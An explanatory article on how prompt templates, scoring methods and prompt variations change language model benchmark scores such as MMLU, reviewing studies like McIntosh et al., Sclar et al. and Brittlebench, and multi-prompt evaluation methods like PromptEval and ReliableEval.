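# How prompt choice changes language model benchmark scores

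## How prompts enter a benchmark score, and what McIntosh et al. objected to

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, plus a rule for scoring a model's responses. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and others use them to compare models. One widely used benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law.

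A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. Someone therefore has to write each benchmark question into a prompt, and the dataset leaves most of the decisions about that prompt open. Prompt sensitivity means that a model's answers or score change when the prompt changes but the task does not. *Inadequacies of Large Language Model Benchmarks* (McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 benchmarks and listed the handling of prompts among their weaknesses. This criticism covers several separate decisions made between taking a question from the dataset and scoring the answer.

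### From dataset to prompt

Take a made-up astronomy question in the MMLU style: which planet has the shortest year, with Mercury, option B, as the correct answer. An evaluator inserts it into a prompt template, the fixed text and layout that every question in the benchmark shares. The original MMLU code, from the University of California, Berkeley, would produce this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

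Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Jupiter
Answer:
```

The January 2023 version of the Evaluation Harness, a program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI that runs many benchmarks, would produce this:

```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
Choices:
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Jupiter
Answer:
```

The templates come from Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a 2023 post by the company that runs that public ranking of models. Its staff had gone looking for the reason why Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower on MMLU in their ranking than in Meta's own paper. Between the two layouts an evaluator has made at least five choices:

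| Choice | Original MMLU code | Evaluation Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | Names the subject | None |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | None | "Choices:" |
| Option labels | A. B. C. D. | A. B. C. D. |
| Closing cue | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |

The last two rows also show choices, though both programs make the same ones. The options could instead be labeled (A), [A] or 1. Surface features like these labels, spacing and capital letters make up the prompt format.

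The few-shot examples come next. These are solved questions that the evaluator places before the one to be answered. They show the model what sort of reply to give and tend to raise scores. MMLU evaluators usually include five. Someone has to choose and order them, and Hugging Face noted that the order can differ between programs even when the examples are the same.

The evaluator may also ask for chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When Google presented Gemini Ultra, a company blog post compared the model's MMLU score of 90.04%, obtained with an elaborate chain-of-thought method, with a score for OpenAI's GPT-4 from ordinary five-example prompting. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, pointed out that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with ordinary five-example prompting. The reported score for GPT-4 was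 86.4%, so the choice of method determined which model scored higher.

### From output to score

Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Evaluators use these probabilities to produce a score in three main ways.

They can compare **option probabilities**. The original MMLU code looks only at the letters A, B, C and D and takes the one with the highest probability as the model's answer, whatever the model would in fact have written. The January 2023 harness compared whole answers instead, such as "B. Mercury". An answer made up of the tokens t₁ to tₙ then receives the sum

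log P(t₁ | prompt) + log P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. Some evaluators also choose to divide the sum by n to correct for this.

With **string matching**, the model writes a reply and a program checks it against the expected text. Hugging Face gave an example of a model that ranked the right letter highest of the four but would have written the word "Zygote". It earns the point under the first method but not under string matching. Evaluators cannot always use the first method, because many companies do not disclose token probabilities to outside users. For that reason, Mai and Liang, who work on Stanford University's HELM evaluation framework, had their program check generated letters. Anthropic's Claude 3 replied in full sentences, so they had to add an instruction, for that model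 alone, to answer with a single letter.

String matching and option probabilities are both forms of rule-based scoring, which can mark a correct answer wrong. A LessWrong post, *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, reports that Anthropic's small Haiku models scored higher on a programming benchmark when the prompts contained more typos. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code, and the grading program did not check them all. With more typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block about a fifth of the time, so the grader missed less of its code. The rise disappeared once the investigators graded every block.

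The remaining method is an **LLM judge**, a second language model that checks whether the response matches the reference answer. A judge can accept "Mercury, because it orbits closest to the Sun" where a strict program looking for the letter B would not. It can also make mistakes, and someone has to write a prompt for it too.

Hugging Face ran the same MMLU questions through three programs. Some of the scores, in percent:

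| Model | Original code (letter probabilities) | HELM (generated letter) | Harness, January 2023 (whole-answer probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA 65B leads in the first two columns and Falcon 40B in the third. GPT-NeoX scores close to the 25% that random guessing would give, but gains seven points with the harness. The programs differed in both template and scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to LLaMA's 15-point drop. However, the first two programs use nearly the same template and their scores are close, which suggests that most of the gap came from the whole-answer scoring, or perhaps the missing subject line. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original code.

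### The review by McIntosh and colleagues

McIntosh and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2023, selected 23 benchmarks and read the study behind each one, without running any programs of this kind. Their paper appeared as a preprint in February 2024, was revised that October, and was published in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026. Other researchers now cite it for wider claims. For example, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) cite the journal version in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* when they argue that benchmark designers rarely check scores against results in actual use.

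The method borrows from cybersecurity audits, which look at people, process and technology. The reviewers drew up eleven possible inadequacies and gave each benchmark one of three marks for each: present and unacknowledged, acknowledged but unresolved, or resolved or absent. The "prevalence" of an inadequacy is the number of benchmarks with either of the first two marks. Three of the eleven entries bear on prompts. Counting the individual marks gives this breakdown:

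| Entry | Prevalence (of 23) | Unacknowledged | Acknowledged but unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineering | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Inconsistent implementation | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Response variability | 22 | 18 | 4 |

The prompt engineering entry concerns how prompts are worded. McIntosh et al. argue that leading or ambiguous wording can make a model look better or worse than it is, and that differences in wording make results hard to compare between studies. The inconsistent implementation entry covers research teams running the same benchmark in different ways, for instance with different few-shot examples, or with chain-of-thought in one laboratory and not in another. The Gemini comparison is an example. McIntosh et al. class both entries as "processual" rather than the more usual "procedural", because they take "procedural" to refer to specific steps or methods, and they mean the general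 nature and development of a process.

Response variability has the highest count of the three but is the least useful as evidence about prompts. McIntosh et al. place it under technology, and it mainly covers generic tests that may misjudge models built for a particular format or use. They mark down MMLU because GPT-3 did poorly on subjects that need calculation, such as elementary mathematics. For AgentBench, which tests models as agents in games and on websites, they cite the gap between commercial and open models. Neither observation involves a change of prompt, so the count does not show that 22 of 23 benchmarks have prompt-sensitive scores.

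An appendix gives the reasons for each adverse mark on prompt engineering. McIntosh and colleagues write that MMLU's creators used various prompts without examining whether the wording introduced bias. HELM used one standard few-shot method for all models and reported that scores changed with the formatting, and it received the milder mark, acknowledged but unresolved. M3KE, a test of school and professional knowledge in Chinese, also used a single prompt for every model, but it received the harsher mark because its creators did not discuss how the wording might distort results. A uniform prompt was evidently not enough to satisfy the reviewers, but the appendix does not explain the nine favorable marks, so it is hard to tell what would have been.

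### Where the 5% figure comes from

The review gives only one figure for the effect of prompt format, a shift in accuracy of approximately 5% from changes such as replacing (A) with [A] or adding extra spaces. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), a post by four of the company's staff about their difficulties with evaluations, which includes it in a list of problems with MMLU. According to the post, relabeling the options from (A) to (1) or adding a single space after the option label can also have this effect. The post names no model, gives no data, and does not make clear whether 5% means percentage points or a proportion of the score.

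As first posted in February, *Inadequacies of Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2024) said such changes "could" shift accuracy by about 5%. The October revision said more firmly that they "have been shown to" do so, with the same Anthropic post as the only reference. The review also cites the post for the next item in Anthropic's list, that laboratories run MMLU differently, some with few-shot examples or chain-of-thought. Both of the review's concrete examples of prompt effects therefore come from one company's account of its own experience. The account is plausible, and the people who wrote it had run the tests, but it is weak support for a general figure.

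### The remedy, and what the counts can bear

McIntosh and colleagues ask benchmark designers to write clear, neutral and consistent prompts, and they want standard protocols for running each benchmark. They worry partly that, without a standard, a developer could game a benchmark by tuning a model to do well on one style of prompt.

The February version instead described the problem as the difficulty of writing prompts that bring out what a model can do, which evaluators call elicitation. This aim can conflict with using the same prompt for every model, because one prompt may suit some models better than others. Anthropic had already complained that HELM's common prompts left out the dialogue format on which the company trained Claude. The review does not say which aim should take priority.

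The counts in McIntosh et al. show how often a group of reviewers, reading the published studies, judged a problem to be present. McIntosh et al. acknowledge that these judgments are partly subjective. The standard was low, at least as the *Inadequacies of Large Language Model Benchmarks* preprint first described it, since one counter-example was enough to establish an inadequacy. But they gave a study the benefit of the doubt when they could not tell whether it had dealt with a problem.

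The counts do not measure how far any score moved. McIntosh and colleagues chose not to reproduce results because of the time required and because model updates might change the outcome midway. A benchmark whose scores shift by half a point when the prompt is reworded could therefore receive the same mark as one whose scores shift by twenty. A favorable mark also does not prove that scores are stable, since nobody tested those benchmarks with a second prompt for the review.

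The sample is small, and only five or six of the 23 studies had been peer reviewed (the revised paper gives both figures). *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) later examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few offer rigorous evaluations. This is much stronger evidence of how common weak practice is. But it reviews benchmarks as published, and the size of a prompt's effect on a score can only be measured by running the models.

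## Experiments that change the prompt and keep the task

Researchers measure prompt sensitivity by giving a model the same questions under several prompts and comparing the scores. Early experiments found very large differences. Later work traced much of this variation to the scoring or to vague prompts, but some sensitivity remains.

### Formats with the same meaning

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the prompt format. They wrote a set of rules, called a grammar, to generate the formats. Each field in a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The rules can change the separator, the capitalization, the spacing between fields and the labels on a list of options, but not the words of the descriptor. "Passage: … Answer: …" is therefore equivalent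 to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …" but not to "Text: … Reply: …".

The spread for one model on one task is the highest accuracy across the formats minus the lowest:

spread = maxᵢ accuracy(pᵢ) − minᵢ accuracy(pᵢ),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the formats. Running every format on every question is expensive, so a program called FormatSpread treats the search as a bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts: it tries formats on small batches of questions and gives more batches to the ones that look promising. It spends half its budget looking for the best format and half looking for the worst, and with 320 formats and 51,200 trials it came within one percentage point of the true spread.

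The main experiment covered 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each. The models were mainly from Meta's LLaMA-2 and the Falcon families, and each prompt included one or five few-shot examples. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions). Testing only ten formats gives a lower bound on the spread. Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing twenty instead would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks.

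Differences of this size can change which model looks better. Sclar et al. took cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, then switched both models to another format. The other model then led by at least two points with probability 0.141. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant.

A good format for one model was often a poor one for another. When one format beat another on one model, it did so on a different model in only 56 to 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is a problem for the standard protocols that McIntosh et al. recommend, because a shared prompt may happen to favor one of the models.

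### Few-shot examples and combined changes

Sclar and colleagues kept the few-shot examples and their order fixed because earlier work had shown that these also affect the output. In one such study, Zhao and colleagues (2021) linked the instability to biases in the model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarizes these biases as a tendency to favor answers that appear often among the examples, the answer in the last example, and common words. In a test that asks whether film reviews are positive or negative, a final example labeled "positive" could therefore make the model more likely to answer "positive" in doubtful cases.

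DOVE, a dataset that Eliya Habba and colleagues released in 2025, varies the wording of the instructions, the delimiters, the option labels and the few-shot examples together. This design is closer to practice, since templates written by two different laboratories will usually differ by more than one punctuation mark. DOVE also shows sensitivity to the prompt.

### How much comes from the scoring

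Sclar et al. already had signs that the scoring method mattered. When they switched from option probabilities, which they used for their main results, to string matching, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, partly because models often wrote none of the valid options.

One task in the paper is to classify stereotypes. When answers were scored by option probabilities, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. With string matching, the same change lowered accuracy from 61.2% to 33.2%. The better format seems to depend on the scoring method.

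Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from rule-based scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates for multiple-choice questions differed in wording, option labels and requested reply format. Hua et al. scored the models both with rules and with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the reference answers.

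On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The likely reason is the wording of the templates. One of them, for example, tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D at that point are a poor guide to its answer.

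Rankings became steadier too. Hua et al. ranked the models under each template and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of templates. This figure is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The averages for the four open models were:

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
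| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With four models, swapping two that are next to each other in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.92 means the ranking rarely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the ranking still changed often. The paper's main figure for GPQA under the judge is 0.90, but this includes three models from OpenAI and Google that have no rule-based result for comparison.

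On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the rule-based program can recognize equivalent expressions, and its rankings were about as stable as the judge's (0.96 in both cases). The instability therefore comes from rules that do not fit the model's output, and better rules can fix it. Hua et al. also tested an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the standard deviation of its scores fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 under the judge. The stable results are therefore unlikely to be explained simply by newer models being less sensitive to prompts.

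### Stable totals, unstable answers

To check the judge, three students hand-graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Their grades agreed closely with the judge's on the multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions received the same grade under every template, compared with only 52% on GPQA. Gemma-2 answered the remaining GPQA questions correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others.

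These changes can cancel out in the total score. If a new template corrects ten wrong answers and makes ten right answers wrong, the score stays the same. The sample is small and covers one model, but Sadrieh found a similar pattern in four models from two families. On average, 54% of the variability in question-level results came from the interaction between template and question, and a single template was rarely the best or worst for every question. Hua and colleagues therefore have a stronger case about benchmark scores than about how the models behave on any given question.

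The wording of the judge's own prompt can matter too. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models the same items under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated an instruction word for word to measure how often a judge's answer changes when the wording doesn't, and subtracted this from how often its answers differed between the two wordings.

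Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 5.7 points when judges assessed whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Grouping the five ratings into "high" and "low" removed more than half of the coherence effect, so much of it came from small changes in rating.

None of these tasks gave the judge a reference answer. Checking whether "Mercury" matches "B. Mercury" is probably easier than rating coherence, so the figures don't apply directly to Hua et al. They got almost the same results when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, but they report no test with a reworded judging prompt, which would have been more relevant.

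### Prompts that leave out the instructions

Some of the sensitivity may come from prompts that never explain the task. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts, which contain no instructions, with prompts that state the task and list the possible answers. They used ten prompts of each kind. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, scored by option probabilities, show how much this can matter. Each cell gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the prompts in brackets:

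| Version of the model | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
| Instruction-tuned | 51.2 (20.7) | 68.9 (0.7) |
| Instruction-tuned, with few-shot examples | 66.7 (2.4) | 69.4 (0.2) |

With minimal prompts, the model often gave the possible answers very low probabilities, sometimes below one in ten thousand, and gave irrelevant words much higher ones. Scoring by option probabilities still picks the most probable option, so the chosen answer can be close to random.

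Instructions did not always help. On AG News, a dataset for sorting news stories by topic, they lowered accuracy for all three base models when answers were scored by option probabilities. Combining an instruction-tuned model with few-shot examples was the most consistent remedy.

Pecher and colleagues list Sclar et al. among the studies that used prompts without instructions. This appears to be a mistake, since Sclar and colleagues describe starting each prompt with the task's instruction, followed by the few-shot examples. Missing instructions therefore can't explain the 7.5-point median. The scoring and the models of the time may each explain some of it.

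### Typos, padding and paraphrase

The studies so far mostly used small or older models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. The team, based largely at Meta, released the study in March 2026 and revised it in October. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA, in four ways. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original prompt to the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six benchmarks:

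| Kind of change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing function words, extra spaces | 6.49 | 9.32 | 9.42 |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends | 1.87 | 0.77 | 21.61 |
| Added text | A persona or an emotional appeal | 1.56 | 4.75 | 14.78 |
| Paraphrase | Rewording by GPT-4o | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.00 |

Among six open-weight models, which anyone can download, a single prompt change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That counts any change in order, even a swap between two models with similar scores. Rank correlations better show the size of the changes. With no few-shot examples, adding spaces around punctuation gave rankings with an average correlation of 0.91 with the original, while padding with line breaks gave 0.63. Swapping two neighbors in a list of six gives 0.94, so the spaces changed the ranking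 little and the line breaks changed it substantially.

This study and Hua et al. mostly changed different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Hua et al. reworded templates and left the questions intact. The closest match in the table is paraphrase, which lowered Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points. Runs of extra spaces lowered it by 6.49 points, and typos by 4.28. The typo setting was severe, with each word having a 50% chance of getting a typo. Poor performance on such text is a weakness in a product that people type into, but it matters less for published benchmark scores because evaluators do not normally use questions with so many errors.

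GPT-5 fits this account less well. It lost 5.66 points under paraphrase, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4. It also lost 3.7 points when Romanou and colleagues added spaces around punctuation, while Opus 4.5 lost only 0.2. These changes are very different but GPT-5's losses are similar, so both losses might have a common cause other than the wording. Each prompt had only one run, so there isn't enough data to tell. GPT-5 also ran at its minimal reasoning setting, and its results could differ with more reasoning.

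Some of the drop in scores may also come from the scoring method. The scoring program read only the answer the model placed inside a special tag, so a correct reply without a readable tag could count as wrong. In the experiment described earlier, typos changed how Anthropic's Haiku models laid out their code, and the prompt changes here could similarly affect how models format their answers.

The changes did not always preserve the task. GPT-5 checked 2,400 altered multiple-choice questions and found that only five had lost information needed for the answer, but this check did not cover HumanEval, a programming benchmark the team tested separately. On HumanEval, word-level changes cut the score of Alibaba's Qwen-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%, because models copied broken names such as "numbe r" into their code.

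Asking Opus 4.5 for chain-of-thought only slightly reduced the harm from typos, missing function words and extra spaces. In Romanou et al., these changes lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought and by 2.38 points with it. The same kinds of change lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 6.5 points in the main experiment. The drops may be smaller here partly because this analysis left out questions where the program failed to extract an answer. It also pooled all the questions, which gave large benchmarks more weight, and the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

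### What share of the variation comes from prompts

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers comes from the prompt. They gave each correct answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0, and divided the variance into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions.

The between-question part reflects that some questions are harder than others. The within-question part reflects answers that change with the prompt. Suppose a test has four questions, and a model answers two of them correctly under every prompt, one under half of the prompts and one under none. If p is the proportion of prompts under which the model gets a question right, the variance within that question is p(1 − p):

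| Question | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.0625 |

The total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Prompt choice accounts for 0.0625 of this (27%), and differences between the questions account for the remaining 0.172.

The prompt part made up about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares do not measure how much a model's total score changes from prompt to prompt. If a model answered each question correctly under 90% of prompts, there would be no variance between questions and the prompt share would be 100%. Its total score could still be 90% under every prompt, as long as it missed different questions each time.

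The shares also depend on the choice of prompt changes, since harsher changes increase the share attributed to the prompt. With only one run per prompt, random variation in the model's output also counts as prompt sensitivity, so Romanou et al. treat their figure as an upper bound.

There is less evidence on newer models. The GPT-5 version in the study dates from August 2025. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested more recent models, but only as judges. When the models judged whether statements were true, rewording reduced agreement by 1.6 points for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 10.0 points for an older Gemini Flash model. But it also reduced agreement by 10.2 points for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which is fairly recent, so newer judges are not always less sensitive to rewording.

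## Scoring a model over many prompts: best, average or worst

One response to prompt sensitivity is multi-prompt evaluation, which scores a model on many prompt templates and reports either a summary or the whole distribution of scores. The summary can be the best, average or worst score, and this choice can change which model ranks highest.

### Different statistics for different users

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran 6.5 million individual tests of 20 models on 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions, then removed faulty versions by hand, which left about 200 paraphrases per task. On 15 of these 25 tasks, they found two paraphrases that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. They ran the main test on 16 open models, but only the 11 largest were tested on tasks from BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult problems.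 They ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models because of the cost.

They proposed three metrics. If s₁ to sₖ are a model's accuracies under k templates, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

maximum = the highest of s₁, …, sₖ

average = (s₁ + … + sₖ) / k

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

The maximum score across prompts suits developers building one application, who can keep the best template they find. The average suits companies presenting a new model, since they can't know which prompts its users will write. The combined score suits platforms that handle many tasks, such as a general chatbot. It rises with the maximum but falls when the average is far below the maximum.

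Suppose two models have these scores, in percent, on the same five prompts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 90, 70, 68, 66, 56 | 78, 77, 76, 75, 74 |
| Best | 90 | 78 |
| Average | 70 | 76 |
| Worst | 56 | 74 |
| Combined | 72 | 76 |

A team should choose model A if it can always use the first prompt, or model B if it expects all five prompts to be equally common.

Mizrahi et al. found a similar contrast on LMentry, a benchmark of simple language tasks. Models built on Meta's LLaMA were competitive with models built on Google's older T5 when each used its best prompt. The LLaMA-based models tended to fall behind when scores were averaged over all prompts, because they did extremely badly on many of the paraphrases. In a task that asks which of two words rhymes with a third, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest best-prompt score, 74%, but averaged only 17%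 and 15%.

Guessing between two words would give 50%. Averages this far below 50% suggest the models often gave replies that the scoring program could not match to either word. Part of the difference between prompts may therefore come from rule-based scoring, as in the experiments by Hua et al.

### Why the best observed score is too high

Sampling error also biases the maximum score upward, which it does not do to the average. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator tests each one on 100 questions. Each score then has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 78 or 79%, so the evaluator would report a gain of eight or nine points from a prompt that is no better than the others. The lowest score would be too low by a similar amount, so the gap between the highest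 and lowest scores would average about 17 points when the true gap is zero.

Evaluators usually give every prompt the same questions, which shrinks the bias. An easy set of questions raises all 20 scores together and does not make any one prompt look better. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is roughly

1.87 × 4.6 × √(1 − ρ) points,

where 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The excess is 8.6 points when ρ is 0 and about 6 points when ρ is 0.5. It disappears when ρ is 1, which happens if the model gets exactly the same questions right under every prompt. Sadrieh found that templates often help on some questions and hurt on others, so ρ may be well below 1 in practice.

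Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another removes the bias. The second score is a fair estimate for the chosen prompt, although a better prompt may exist. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to do this, but their formula for the maximum uses the same questions to choose the prompt and to score it. The bias could be serious on LMentry. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, reports that LMentry tasks have between 26 and 100 questions and more than 200 paraphrases each. With 26 questions, the standard error of a prompt's score can reach 10 points.

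### PromptEval: filling in a sparse table

Running every template on every question takes a lot of compute. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so 100 templates would require 1.4 million answers from each model. Maia Polo et al. developed PromptEval to estimate the results from a small fraction of those answers.

The method starts with a table that has one row per template and one column per question. A cell contains 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and a template's score is the average of its row. PromptEval then works as follows:

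1. **Choose which cells to test.** The program repeatedly picks a template with the fewest tests so far, then a question with the fewest tests. Every template and every question ends up with roughly the same number.
2. **Fit a model to the results.** Each template i has a parameter θᵢ for how well it works, and each question j has a difficulty βⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))). If θᵢ is 1, the model has a 73% chance on a question with difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one with difficulty 2.
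3. **Fill the empty cells** with these probabilities. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a template gets 7 of its 10 tested questions right. If the predictions for the other 90 add up to 61, its estimated score is 68%.
4. **Sort the estimated scores** and read off the quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is the score that about 5% of the templates fall at or below.

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. Other versions calculate θᵢ from features of the template, such as whether it contains colons or dashes, so results for one template also inform the estimates for similar ones.

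To check the method, Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates and compared the true quantiles with estimates from small samples. PromptEval estimated the quantiles accurately from about as much data as two ordinary single-prompt evaluations produce, or 2% of the full table. Medians took the least data to estimate, and extreme quantiles took more.

The formula assumes that a better template raises the chance of a correct answer on every question, which conflicts with Sadrieh's finding. This makes the predictions for individual cells less reliable, but many of the errors should cancel out when the program averages a row.

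On the full MMLU, scores averaged over all 57 subjects changed relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every one. But within single subjects, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. A subject has about 250 questions on average, so if errors were independent, 100 equally good templates would produce a spread of around 15 points by chance. The templates are tested on the same questions, which reduces this figure, but some of the 10 points could still be noise.

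### ReliableEval: how many prompts to run

To estimate a model's average score over all possible prompts, evaluators must decide how many prompts to sample. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate this number for each benchmark.

The evaluator first sets a margin of error and a confidence level. Lior and colleagues suggest one percentage point and 90%. The evaluator then defines the set of acceptable prompts, for example by listing the wordings, option labels and few-shot examples that may vary.

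Next, the evaluator runs one reference model on a large sample of prompts, such as 100, and treats the result as the truth. The evaluator then draws smaller groups of prompts from this sample and records how far each group's average score is from the average for the full sample. The required number of prompts is the smallest group size at which the middle 90% of these differences are no larger than one point and the same condition holds for the variance. Finally, the evaluator runs every model on that many randomly chosen prompts and reports the distribution of scores.

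The number of prompts needed to estimate a model's average score depends mainly on how much its scores vary across prompts. If the standard deviation across prompts is s points, estimating the average to within one point at 90% confidence takes roughly (1.645 × s)² prompts. This gives 11 prompts for a standard deviation of 2 points and 68 for a standard deviation of 5.

Lior et al. found that the number of prompts needed differed between benchmarks and between models on the same benchmark, so a number estimated on one model may be too low for others. A smaller model can still be a useful reference. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many prompts as the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so the number estimated on it was enough for the larger model.

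They also tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found that the score distributions often overlapped, and concluded that there is often no definite winner. But two distributions can overlap even if one model is better on every prompt, so comparing the models prompt by prompt would be a fairer test.

### The case for the best prompt

The argument for scoring a model on its best prompt is that a poor prompt can hide an ability the model has. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks should estimate a model's performance ceiling, the highest score it can reach through changes to the prompt alone. A buyer could then compare models using a suitable prompt for each.

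They connected HELM to DSPy, a program that can write and select prompts automatically, and tested four models on seven benchmarks in general knowledge, reasoning and medicine. One of the automatically written prompts told the model that it was a medical expert in a busy emergency room and that the patient's life might depend on its accuracy. The averages over the seven benchmarks were, in percent:

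| Prompting method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| DSPy layout only | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| DSPy with chain-of-thought | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| The same, with selected examples | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| The same, with selected examples and instructions | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

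The three methods with chain-of-thought beat HELM's fixed prompts by an average of 4 points. Nearly all the gain for the first three models came from asking for chain-of-thought, and searching for better examples and instructions added very little. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering even when not asked to, gained less.

Differences between prompts were also small once the models used chain-of-thought. In a later version of the paper, Aali et al. tested this by running the same prompts with and without chain-of-thought on MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's average score rose from 19.9% to 26.8%, and its standard deviation across prompts fell from 1.0 points to 0.2. For the small Qwen3-4B model, the standard deviation fell from 3.5 points to 1.0.

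The leading model also changed places with a rival, or two lower-ranked models did, on three of the seven benchmarks when each model used its best method. These reversals vary in strength:

| Benchmark | With HELM's fixed prompt | With each model's best method |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini 77.1, Claude 76.3 | Claude 80.6, o3-mini 78.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 84.0, GPT-4o 81.1 | GPT-4o 90.7, Gemini 84.2 |
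| MedCalc-Bench | o3-mini 34.0, Claude 21.0 | Claude 35.3, o3-mini 34.7 |

Each MMLU-Pro score has a margin of error of about three points, so neither ranking is certain. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude's final lead is tiny, but it is important that a 13-point gap disappeared.

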